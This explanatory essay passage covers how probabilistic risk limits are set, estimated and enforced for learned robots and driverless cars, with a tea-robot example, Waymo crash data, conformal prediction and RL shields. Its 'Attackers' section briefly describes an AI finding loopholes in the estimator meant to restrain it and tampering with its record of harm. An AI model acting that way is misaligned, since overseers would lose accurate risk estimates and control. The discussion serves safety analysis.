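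The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive, applies from 20 January 2027. It makes the risk loop a legal duty but sets no number for tolerable risk. Designers must remove or reduce hazards through design where possible, then add protection, and finally tell users about the risks that remain. If a machine's behaviour changes through learning, its control system must not make it act outside its defined task and space for movement, must record data about safety-related decisions, and must let people correct the machine at all times. If a machine uses self-evolving machine-learning software to perform a safety function, an independent body must check it before sale. The regulation also covers the psychological stress of working beside a machine. It excludes household appliances that other EU laws on electrical products cover, so the tea robot's maker might first have to settle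 whether the robot is a machine or an appliance.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, throughout the system's life. They must reduce these risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. Providers choose these thresholds themselves, but the thresholds must be appropriate for the system's purpose.

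None of these rules sets a numerical risk limit for the individual actions of a robot that has learned its behaviour. A manufacturer can work around this by adding a separate, conventional safety controller that limits the arm's speed and stops it if the cup tilts too far, whatever the learned software commands. This fits existing standards well because engineers can calculate the controller's failure rate without understanding the software. But a tilt sensor can't detect whether the robot is about to set the cup down on a table or on the arm of a chair where a child is sleeping.

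The manufacturer could also derive a limit for each delivery from an annual limit. If it adopted the railway engineers' figure of 1 light injury in 1,000 years of exposure and divided it equally among a year's 3,650 deliveries, each delivery could have at most a 1 in 3.65 million chance of a scald. No regulator has approved that figure for tea robots, and the manufacturer would still have to show that its robot met the limit.

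### Are the numbers more than conventions?

Many of these figures arguably look more scientific than they are. Regulators assumed that an airliner has 100 catastrophic failure conditions. If they had assumed 1,000, the limit for each would be 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 1 billion. HSE's caps are powers of ten, and no evidence shows that 1 in 10,000 is a better limit for the public than 1 in 8,000 or 1 in 20,000.

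HSE largely accepts this. It describes its criteria as "merely guidelines" for people to interpret with common sense. It also notes that the limits "rarely bite", because most British industries do much better and public concern often rules out a risk long before it reaches them. HSE varies the figures to suit the decision. It normally advises against new housing near a chemical plant if the risk of death is above 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of the general limit for the public, because refusing permission for a new house costs less than changing existing houses and plants. *ISO/IEC Standard 53-940 Guide 51* (Billarand, 2021), a presentation to radiation-protection specialists, allows similar flexibility, describing the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable as "not a single value".

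A limit can be a convention and still be useful. Nobody can prove that 50 kilometres per hour is the correct speed limit for a town, but drivers know how fast they may go, and the town is safer than if each driver decided. Without a numerical limit, a manufacturer under pressure to sell can call almost any risk reasonable. The admission that the caps rarely decide cases is a more serious objection to them. Most cases depend on good practice and the duty to take affordable precautions, and a new kind of robot has little established practice to follow.

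Safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that industry also misuses the limits. One easy mistake is to compare each hazard separately with a limit meant for a person's total risk. A robot with ten hazards, each just within the limit, would expose its owner to nearly ten times the limit.

The more serious objection is that an average doesn't show who bears the risk. Suppose a tenth of the tea robot's owners have shaky hands and suffer half of all the scalds. The average owner has 0.036 scalds a year, but owners with shaky hands have about 0.18, and everyone else has 0.02. Owners with shaky hands are then no safer using the robot than carrying the tea themselves, if they are as steady on their feet as the woman in the example. A maker that publishes only the average misleads the owners most at risk,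 even though the figure is accurate.

Regulators also consider how risk is distributed among people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assesses risk for a hypothetical person with a stated exposure to the hazard, and uses stricter criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes near chemical plants. For gas appliances, it let concern for people at greater risk, including the young, override the averaged figures. The European Commission's rules forbid driverless vehicles from weighing lives by personal characteristics or prioritising passengers' lives over those of people outside the vehicle. Under the British draft principles, no group of road users should face a disproportionate increase in risk.

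These protections deal with part of the problem. The draft principles don't specify how large an increase is disproportionate. The European figure of one death per 10 million hours combines passengers, cyclists and pedestrians in a single rate, so a manufacturer could meet it with a vehicle that was extremely safe for passengers but no safer than a human driver for cyclists. To prevent that, a regulator would have to set a separate limit for cyclists and collect enough data to check it.

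## How the probability of injury is estimated

A limit on the risk to cyclists, or to robot owners with shaky hands, helps only if someone can check whether a machine meets it. The tea robot's figure of 1 in 100,000 came from multiplying three assumed numbers. A real manufacturer would have to estimate those numbers or count scalds directly.

### Chance, wrong models and missing outcomes

Part of the manufacturer's uncertainty comes from chance. For example, the woman may sneeze just as the cup arrives. With more data, the manufacturer can learn how often that happens, but not whether it will happen this morning.

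The manufacturer may also not know which model of its robot is right. Suppose a new gripper probably has a 1 in a million chance of causing a scald on each delivery, but there is a 10 per cent probability that a design flaw raises the chance to 1 in 10,000 (again, all numbers about the tea robot are illustrative). The average is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 92,000, close to the old robot's figure. But in 100,000 homes the old robots scald about ten people a day, while the new ones scald either one a day or a hundred. A single day's deliveries would show which.

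Finally, the manufacturer's models may all omit a type of accident. If nobody thought of cats, the calculated probability leaves out the scalds they cause, as does a robot's own estimate when its software cannot represent cats. Counting injuries during a test includes scalds whatever their cause, but it misses accidents too rare to occur during the test.

Simulation can find some accidents that nobody foresaw. *TeraSim* (2025) describes software that simulates everyday traffic in which crashes can arise, instead of replaying prewritten scenarios. In about 6,000 runs, the driving program Autoware Universe crashed about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The program received perfect information about the vehicles around it, so the figure leaves out sensing errors. A simulator may combine events in ways its makers did not expect, but it cannot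 produce a hazard they never programmed, such as a cat running across the road.

### The rule of three

Suppose the robot makes *n* deliveries without scalding anyone. If each delivery has the same probability *p* of a scald, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest *p* they cannot rule out satisfies

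(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, or

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 deliveries without a scald to show that the robot scalds the woman on no more than 1 delivery in 100,000. One robot making ten deliveries a day would take 82 years, but a thousand robots would take a month. The thousand robots would need ten months to show that the lid reduces the chance to 1 in a million.

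The 95 per cent means that a robot that exceeds the limit will pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that a robot which has passed meets the limit, because that also depends on what share of the manufacturer's robots meet the limit.

The test also fails most robots that only just meet the limit. A robot that scalds on exactly 1 delivery in 100,000 would average three scalds in 300,000 deliveries, so it has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. For a 90 per cent chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million. The manufacturer could plan a longer test that allows one scald, which takes about 474,000 deliveries, but it has to choose the length beforehand. If it keeps extending the test until the robot passes, it will pass robots that exceed the limit more often than one time in 20.

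The calculation assumes that the test deliveries resemble the real ones. A thousand robots in a thousand homes will encounter more kinds of floor, cup and visitor than one robot that serves the same woman for 82 years. Even so, the test may include too few owners with shaky hands to estimate their risk well. If they make up a tenth of the sample, they receive only 30,000 of the 300,000 deliveries, and if none of them is injured, the test supports an upper limit of only 1 in 10,000 on the probability of injury for this group. The calculation also assumes that owners report every scald, and the estimate will be too low if they don't.

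### How far a car must drive

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this kind of reasoning to driverless cars in a report for RAND. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to a summary of the study in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The rule of three gives the same figure:

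3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. The relative error in a count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, needs about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock found that some comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that the fleets of the time would need tens or hundreds of years to do the driving required. They concluded that test driving alone could not show the cars were safe before consumers started using them.

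Fleets have grown much larger since then. Waymo reported in June 2026 that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But the cars were already carrying passengers, so the public was exposed to the risk while the company collected the evidence.

### Failures too rare to test for

Software that controls an aircraft has to meet much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 1 in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy could expect to wait more than a million years for it to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. A single failure would also be too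 little evidence for a reliable estimate.

Butler and Finelli then examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But each fault is rarer than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

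Alternatively, three teams can write separate programs for the same task, and a voting device can follow the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion. But separate teams tend to find the same parts of a problem hard. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program received a million inputs each, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The tea robot's manufacturer would make the same mistake if it fitted two tilt sensors that each miss 1 spill in 1,000 and claimed that both miss only 1 in a million, because steam from the cup could make both fail at once.

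These arguments concern extreme reliability, which Butler and Finelli define as less than one failure in 10 million hours. They accept that testing works for more modest claims. In a month, a thousand robots can demonstrate a scald rate of 1 in 100,000 deliveries. But if 1 scald in 10,000 is fatal, the death rate is 1 in a billion deliveries. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion deliveries without a death, which would take a thousand robots more than 800 years.

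Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of software reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Yet according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical tests for software at its strictest grade, SIL 4, while recognising that they can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. SIL 4 allows one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so a test with no failures would have to last 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years on one machine.

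### What a software update does to the evidence

A test supports a claim about the version tested. The mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends RAND's argument but points out that it assumes no change in the system or in how people use it. An update breaks this assumption. Suppose a thousand tea robots receive new software every month. Each version makes about 300,000 deliveries, roughly the number the test requires, so the manufacturer finishes its test just as the next version replaces the one tested.

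Ignoring all the earlier deliveries would be too strict if the update only changes the colour of a button. If it changes how the robot grips a cup, the old record may say very little. The manufacturer has to judge how much of the evidence carries over, and that judgment can matter more than the count. Suppose each update has a 1 per cent chance of introducing a fault that scalds someone on 1 delivery in 1,000. The possibility of such a fault adds

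1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

to the average chance of a scald, which doubles it.

But a fault this large is easy to find. By the rule of three, 3,000 deliveries without a scald rule it out with 95 per cent confidence, so the manufacturer could install the update in 30 homes for ten days before sending it to everyone. A trial this short wouldn't reveal a fault that only doubled the old scald rate. The people in those 30 homes also bear more than their share of the risk, and should know this.

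### Waymo's injury record

Driverless taxis have driven enough miles for their injury crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone behind the wheel through January 2025. The data on Waymo's crashes came from reports that federal rules require. The human benchmark came from police reports and state mileage figures for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

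Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in which anyone reported an injury, an airbag deployed, or someone appeared to be seriously injured or worse. The biggest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Those that caused any injury were 96 per cent less frequent (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99), and those that set off an airbag were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common, though a real increase in the rare types could easily have gone undetected.

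Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. It had 90 per cent fewer than drivers of new cars with modern driver-assistance features, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the difference.

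Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while driverless car companies had to report even trivial ones. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent. Only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate a rate, and its driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

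The reviewers' judgments are subjective, but mistakes in them probably don't explain the result, which is based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. If the reviewers had wrongly dismissed another 64, Waymo's correct rate would have been 2.56 crashes per million miles, still 37 per cent below the human rate. The 95 per cent range for the reduction, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 60 to 76 per cent.

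The results vary by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a rate 4 per cent above the human one in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistent judgments about which crashes people report. In its headline, it called the human safety bar "way too low", an objection that applies to any comparison with the average driver. The study left out motorways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars, and did not match the human miles to the times of day when Waymo's cars drove.

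None of this shows how safe other companies' cars are. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files crash reports, but it has no mileage data, so it can compare only the types of crashes they have, not how often they crash.

### Do the data settle deaths?

Waymo's record does not yet show that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the fatality rate RAND used, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. They would have had a better than even chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would have proved little. The study tested only outcomes frequent enough to analyze statistically at that mileage, and it counted deaths together with serious injuries.

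Waymo has since published larger totals, which have not been peer reviewed. EVwire reported that over 220 million miles, up to March 2026, the cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had, a difference of 45 crashes. These figures imply about 48 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. If chance in those 3 crashes is the only source of error, the reduction could be between about 82 and 99 per cent. This is strong evidence about serious injuries, provided the benchmark is sound.

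By September 2026 the total had reached 271 million miles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This is just short of RAND's 275 million, so even with no deaths, Waymo could barely show that its cars were no worse than average. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles. To show that its cars had at most half the human death rate, it would need 550 million miles without a death. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate since 2014 between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, which includes country roads and motorways as well as city streets.

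The reduction in serious injuries makes a reduction in deaths likely, because most things that prevent serious crashes should also prevent fatal ones. But a rare software failure could kill people, and that risk would not be reflected in the injury figures. The figures also combine miles driven on different versions of the cars' software.

### Conformal prediction

A robot can use a method called conformal prediction to put a margin, with a known error rate, around its prediction of where the woman's hand will be in half a second. It can't judge how far to trust that prediction from an average over millions of miles.

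The manufacturer first collects *n* recorded predictions that it did not use to train the software. For each, it measures how far the hand was from the predicted place, and it sorts these errors from smallest to largest. To allow an error rate of *ε*, it takes the error at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up

and uses that as the margin. With 999 recordings and an error rate of 1 in 100, *k* is 990. If the 990th error is 12 centimetres, the robot assumes that the hand will be within 12 centimetres of the predicted place.

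The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new prediction is made under the same conditions as the 999 recordings, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. Its chance of exceeding the 990th recorded error is therefore at most 10 in 1,000. The argument doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve or that the software predicts well, though bad software will produce a wide margin.

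A guarantee of 1 in 100,000 still requires at least 99,999 recordings, because with fewer the formula requires an error larger than any recorded. This is a third of the number needed under the rule of three, but the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of recordings the manufacturer might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a margin that is too small.

Liu and colleagues fixed people's top speed in advance and then compared their model with video of pedestrians in Zurich. A conformal method would derive the speed from the video instead. The thousands of test cases come from only 420 pedestrians, so they are not independent, and it would be safer to take one number from each person, such as their highest speed. For an error rate of 1 in 20, the limit would be the 400th-lowest of the 420 speeds. The lowest error rate the data could support is 1 in 421, however many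 video frames each person appears in.

The guarantee fails when conditions change, because the new error is then no longer equally likely to take any rank. A limit on people's speed estimated from an ordinary afternoon in Zurich will be too low when they run for shelter from the rain. The robot can also cause the change itself. If it uses the new margin to pass closer to the woman, she may start to pull her arm away, which she never did in the recordings.

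Even in unchanged conditions, the error rate is an average over all scenes. Suppose the margin fails on 1 per cent of quiet mornings but on 40 per cent of mornings when the grandson is visiting, which is one morning in ten. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.049

so the robot meets a 5 per cent limit while its predictions are wrong on almost half the mornings when a child is in the room. The manufacturer can calculate a separate margin for those mornings, if it has enough recordings of them. Nor is a prediction error an injury, since the hand may move outside the margin and still miss the cup.

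### The most cautious plausible theory

A robot could also consider several explanations of what it sees and estimate the probability of injury from the most worrying one that remains plausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop this idea for AI systems in general in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories of the world, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority may overrule a correct warning. But if it uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, the true probability can be no higher than that.

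Some theories fit the data better than others, so the system gives each theory a probability and updates it by Bayes' theorem. For the tea robot, the theories might be these:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Chance of a scald |
|---|---|---|
| The cup's handle is sound | 90% | 1 in a million |
| The handle is slightly loose | 9% | 1 in 20,000 |
| The handle is about to break | 1% | 1 in 50 |

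The system ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If *α* is 0.05, the system keeps the loose-handle theory, which has 9% out of a combined 99%, and drops the breaking-handle theory. The highest chance of a scald under any remaining theory is then 1 in 20,000, so a robot with a limit of 1 in 10,000 may bring the tea. If *α* is 0.005, the system also keeps the breaking-handle theory, which raises the highest chance to 1 in 50, and the robot must refuse.

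A plain average over the three theories gives about 1 in 4,900, which would also stop the robot. With *α* at 0.05, the method meant to be cautious is less cautious than this average, because it leaves out an improbable theory that predicts a very high chance of harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance among the theories kept, provided that

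*α* < *δ* × (the true theory's probability before any data)

If the true theory started at 1 per cent and the designer wants 95 per cent confidence, *α* must be below 0.0005. The proof still holds if conditions change over time, as long as one of the theories correctly describes how they change. If the data are independent and conditions are fixed, the system can use a simpler bound, based only on the theory for which probability times chance of harm is greatest. In the table, that is the breaking handle. But this bound holds only once there are enough data, and the proof doesn't show how much is enough.

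Both results require the true theory to be on the list from the start. The method deals well with uncertainty about which listed theory is right, but if the real danger is a cat and no theory includes cats, even the most cautious theory may give far too low a probability of injury.

A test of the method used a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever pays a random amount around a fixed average, and the averages depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 theories to consider. The machine explodes if a payment exceeds a certain level, so the best-paying levers are the most dangerous. The player gets at most 25 turns and learns from each payment. Before each turn, a guardrail forbids any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is above a limit. The game ends if the guardrail forbids every lever.

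Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small *α* prevented most explosions but forbade almost everything, so the player earned little. With *α* close to 1, it forbade very little, and explosions were frequent. With values in between, it performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a guardrail that used the plain average. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious method to averaging, even though the true theory was always on the list.

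The limit itself also caused deaths. A guardrail that knew the true probabilities still allowed many explosions when the limit was 1 in 10 per turn. At that level of risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 turns is

1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 0.93

A real home has far more than 1,024 possible theories, and nobody can calculate the probability of each. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate these probabilities, but the networks' errors can then invalidate the guarantee. They also list excessive caution as an open problem, since a simple theory that fits all the data may wrongly predict harm from harmless actions.

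*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by some of the same researchers, takes the idea further. It proposes an AI system that explains observations and answers questions without pursuing goals, and that could block another system's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high. The 2026 work on humanoid robots is a narrower example of a learned check before acting. It uses a single learned estimate of whether a stop will succeed, without a set of rival theories. Neither approach provides a guarantee that holds if the estimator is wrong in a new situation.

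### Attackers

The methods above estimate how often harm occurs when situations arise in the usual way, so they can underestimate the risk when an attacker chooses the situation. Suppose the robot pours tea on the floor only when it sees one particular arrangement of objects, which occurs by chance on 1 delivery in 10 million. A test of 300,000 deliveries has about a 3 per cent chance of including it. But somebody who discovers the arrangement can set it up on purpose and make the robot pour tea on the floor every time.

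More random testing doesn't help much, because an attacker who can observe how the robot responds to small changes can search for the ones that make it perform worse. A clean record of 3 million deliveries would make the failure look rarer without making it harder for the attacker to find. Conformal prediction has the same weakness, since its guarantee holds only if the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones.

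The robot's own planning software can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it. Suppose the estimator badly underestimates the risk of 1 path in 1,000, and the planner compares 1,000 paths and chooses the one with the lowest estimate. The chance that the 1,000 include at least one badly underestimated path is about 63 per cent, and the planner is likely to choose such a path because its estimated risk is so low. An estimator that is right 99.9 per cent of the time on random paths can therefore be wrong on most of the paths the robot takes. Bengio and colleagues worry about a stronger version of this problem, in which a capable AI system learns to find loopholes in the estimator that is supposed to restrain it.

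A system might also interfere with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, the theories "this action causes harm" and "this action leads to a record of harm" predict the same data, so ordinary experience can't distinguish them. One proposal is to keep both theories among the plausible ones. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the system can avoid tampering even the first time.

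Manufacturers can hire people to look for failures deliberately. This finds faults that random tests miss, but it doesn't produce a probability of injury. If the testers find nothing in a month, somebody with more time or a new idea may still find a fault. The chance of an attack also depends on who might want to harm the woman and what they know, which can't be estimated from ordinary deliveries. Limiting the harm itself is more dependable against attacks. Tea at 40 °C won't scald her whether the cup tips by accident or because somebody planned it. An attacker who can also change the temperature setting could get around this limit, unless the robot's heater is physically unable to go higher.

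## How a machine applies a threshold when it acts

Suppose the tea robot has an estimate of the probability of injury for each possible action, either from test records or from the most cautious plausible theory. To apply a threshold rule, its software lists the actions, discards those above the limit, and picks the most useful of the rest. If none are left, the robot takes its fallback action.

On an ordinary morning the list might look like this, with usefulness in cups of tea (all figures are again illustrative):

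| Action | Chance of a scald | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the open cup | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Carry the cup with its lid on | 1 in 1 million | 0.8 |
| Let the tea cool, then carry it | 1 in 10 million | 0.3 |

With a limit of 1 in 10,000, all three actions pass and the robot brings the open cup. With a limit of 1 in 365,000, it brings the cup with the lid on. With a limit of 1 in 100 million, no action passes, and the robot might tell the woman that her tea is in the kitchen.

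This procedure ignores differences in risk below the limit. The robot brings the open cup under the looser limit even though the lid would prevent nine scalds in ten. To avoid this, a designer can have the robot subtract expected harm from benefit for each action that passes, and choose the action with the highest result. If a scald is as bad as 50,000 cups are good, the open cup is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units and the cup with the lid 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, so the robot fits the lid.

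### A limit on a whole task

A delivery consists of many small movements, and each affects which ones are possible next. Engineers write the problem of planning them under a limit on risk as follows. Choose the commands *u*₀, *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ₋₁ to minimise

E[*c*(*x*₀, *u*₀) + *c*(*x*₁, *u*₁) + … + *c*(*x*ₙ₋₁, *u*ₙ₋₁)]

subject to

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *w*ₖ) for every step *k*

*P*(*x*ₖ is unsafe for at least one *k* from 1 to *n*) ≤ Δ

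Here *x*ₖ is the situation at step *k*, including the positions of the robot, the cup and the woman, and *u*ₖ is the command to the motors. The function *f* is a model of how the situation changes, and *w*ₖ is a random disturbance, such as a slipping wheel or a sudden movement of her arm. The cost *c* might be the time a step takes, E is the average over all possible disturbances, and *n* is the number of steps. The last line is the chance constraint, with limit Δ. If Δ is zero, it becomes the zero-probability rule.

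Software can rarely calculate the exact probability in the last line. In *Unconstrained Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation under Uncertainty*, Arul, Park and colleagues describe the usual shortcuts, which are to assume that errors follow a bell curve or that people and robots move in very simple ways. The calculation is also difficult because the steps are related. If the cup is loose in the gripper at step 3, it is probably still loose at step 4.

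The union bound gets around this difficulty:

*P*(injury at step 1, or 2, …, or *n*) ≤ *P*(injury at step 1) + … + *P*(injury at step *n*)

The bound holds however the steps are related, because the sum on the right may count the same bad delivery more than once but never leaves one out. A designer can therefore give each step a share *δ*ₖ of the limit, with the shares adding up to no more than Δ, and check each step separately. But the sum can be much too high. If the same loose grip endangers the woman at all ten steps of a delivery, the bound may be ten times the true risk, and the robot will be more cautious than the limit requires.

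### Uneven shares

Dividing the limit equally among the steps wastes more of it. Suppose a delivery has ten steps and the robot may bump into something on at most 1 delivery in 1,000, so each step gets 1 in 10,000. If the robot's position error follows a bell curve with a typical error of 2 centimetres, it must stay at least 7.4 centimetres from the nearest obstacle. Nine steps take it along a wide hallway with 20 centimetres to spare. The tenth would take it within 6.5 centimetres of an armchair, so it has to go round through the dining room.

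In the hallway, however, the chance of a bump is about 1 in 10²³ per step, so those nine steps use almost none of their shares. The designer could give 9 in 10,000 to the armchair step and divide the remaining 1 in 10,000 among the other nine. The robot must then keep 6.2 centimetres from the armchair and 8.5 centimetres from anything in the hallway. It can now take the direct route, and the limit for the whole delivery stays the same.

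In 2008 Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams proposed iterative risk allocation, a way to find such shares automatically. The software starts with equal shares and computes the best plan. It then moves risk from steps that haven't used their full share to steps that have, and plans again. The old plan still stays within the new shares, so a new round can't make the result worse.

The method doesn't consider who is near the robot at each step. In the example, almost all the risk is now at the armchair. If the grandson is playing there, he bears most of it, so he needs his own limit.

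### A budget for a year and for a fleet

A limit, like any probability of harm, needs a period. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, suggest using the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. For the woman, a year may be more meaningful. A limit of 1 in 100,000 per delivery comes to about 3.6 per cent a year for her household, and to about 365 scalds a year over 10,000 households. A designer who wants to keep each household to 1 per cent a year can work backwards with the union bound:

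0.01 / 3,650 ≈ 1/365,000 per delivery

Such a risk budget is one engineering answer to the skier argument, in which acts that each meet a limit together exceed it.

Equal shares waste an annual budget too. Suppose nine deliveries in ten are easy and have a 1 in a million chance of a scald, while the tenth has a 1 in 60,000 chance because visitors have moved the furniture. A fixed limit of 1 in 365,000 forbids every awkward delivery. But all the year's deliveries together come to

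3,285/1,000,000 + 365/60,000 ≈ 0.0094

which is just within the budget of 0.01.

To share a budget like this, the robot has to keep a running total of the risk it has taken. If the woman has many visitors in spring, the budget may run out in October and she will get no hot tea until January. The designer can reduce this problem by reserving part of the budget for each month. If half the budget is left on 31 December, the total alone would permit a delivery with a 1 in 200 chance of scalding her. The designer can prevent this by also limiting the risk of any single delivery.

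A running total also counts risks that came to nothing, which Könighofer and colleagues list as a drawback. If the woman has had no scald by October, her next cup is no more dangerous than the one in January, yet the robot may refuse to serve it. The best reason to keep counting past risks is that the limit was meant to cover the whole year. If the robot could reset the total after each cup served without a scald, its chance of scalding her at some point in the year could be far above 1 per cent.

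Even if every household stays within its budget, the fleet may scald many people. At 1 per cent a year, 10,000 households have about 100 scalds. To have no more than 10 a year, a manufacturer must keep the chance of a scald on each delivery to 1 in 3.65 million, or 1 in 36.5 million if it sells ten times as many robots. The woman's robot would then have to become more cautious only because other people had bought one, which seems a poor reason to refuse her tea. A fleet total is more useful for decisions that affect every robot at once, such as whether to release a software update.

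### Shields for learned behaviour

Many robots learn what to do by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Including a penalty for accidents in the reward does not guarantee that the learned behaviour will stay within a limit. A separate program called a shield can enforce the limit, either by giving the learning program a list of permitted actions or by replacing a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

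To do this, the shield needs the risk of each action, including the risk of what may happen afterwards. Write *r*(*s*) for the lowest probability of injury that the robot can achieve from situation *s*. The risk of taking action *a* there is

*r*(*s*, *a*) = sum over every possible next situation *s*′ of *P*(*s*′ given *s* and *a*) × *r*(*s*′)

and *r*(*s*) is the smallest of these values over all the available actions. Suppose the short route to the woman's chair leads to a clear hallway 99 times in 100, and otherwise to the cat. The remaining chance of a scald is 1 in a million in the clear hallway and 1 in 2,000 with the cat. The risk of the short route is then

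0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/2,000 ≈ 1/167,000

A longer route avoids the cat and has a risk of 1 in a million.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if

*δ* × *r*(*s*, *a*) ≤ *r*(*s*)

where the designer chooses *δ* between 0 and 1. At 1 the shield permits only the safest action, and at 0 it blocks nothing. If *δ* is 0.1, an action may be up to ten times as risky as the safest one, so the robot may take the short route, which is six times as risky. If *δ* is 0.5, it may not.

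They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. Their software learned in small mazes how the ghosts move, then calculated the chance that a ghost would catch the player within ten steps. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the player won 84 per cent of 300 training games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. With two ghosts the figures were 40 and 4 per cent, and with three ghosts 7 and 1 per cent. With four ghosts in a large maze the player never won, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded, but the shield still raised the score.

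In a 2020 paper, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues also give full results for a simulated warehouse in which a forklift had to avoid other forklifts. Without a shield, it completed 16 per cent of its training runs. This rose to 31 per cent with a shield at the two crossings nearest the exit, 59 per cent with four crossings shielded, and 71 per cent with eight. The comparison shows the benefit of checking the robot in more places, but not the effect of a stricter limit.

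### What a stricter limit costs

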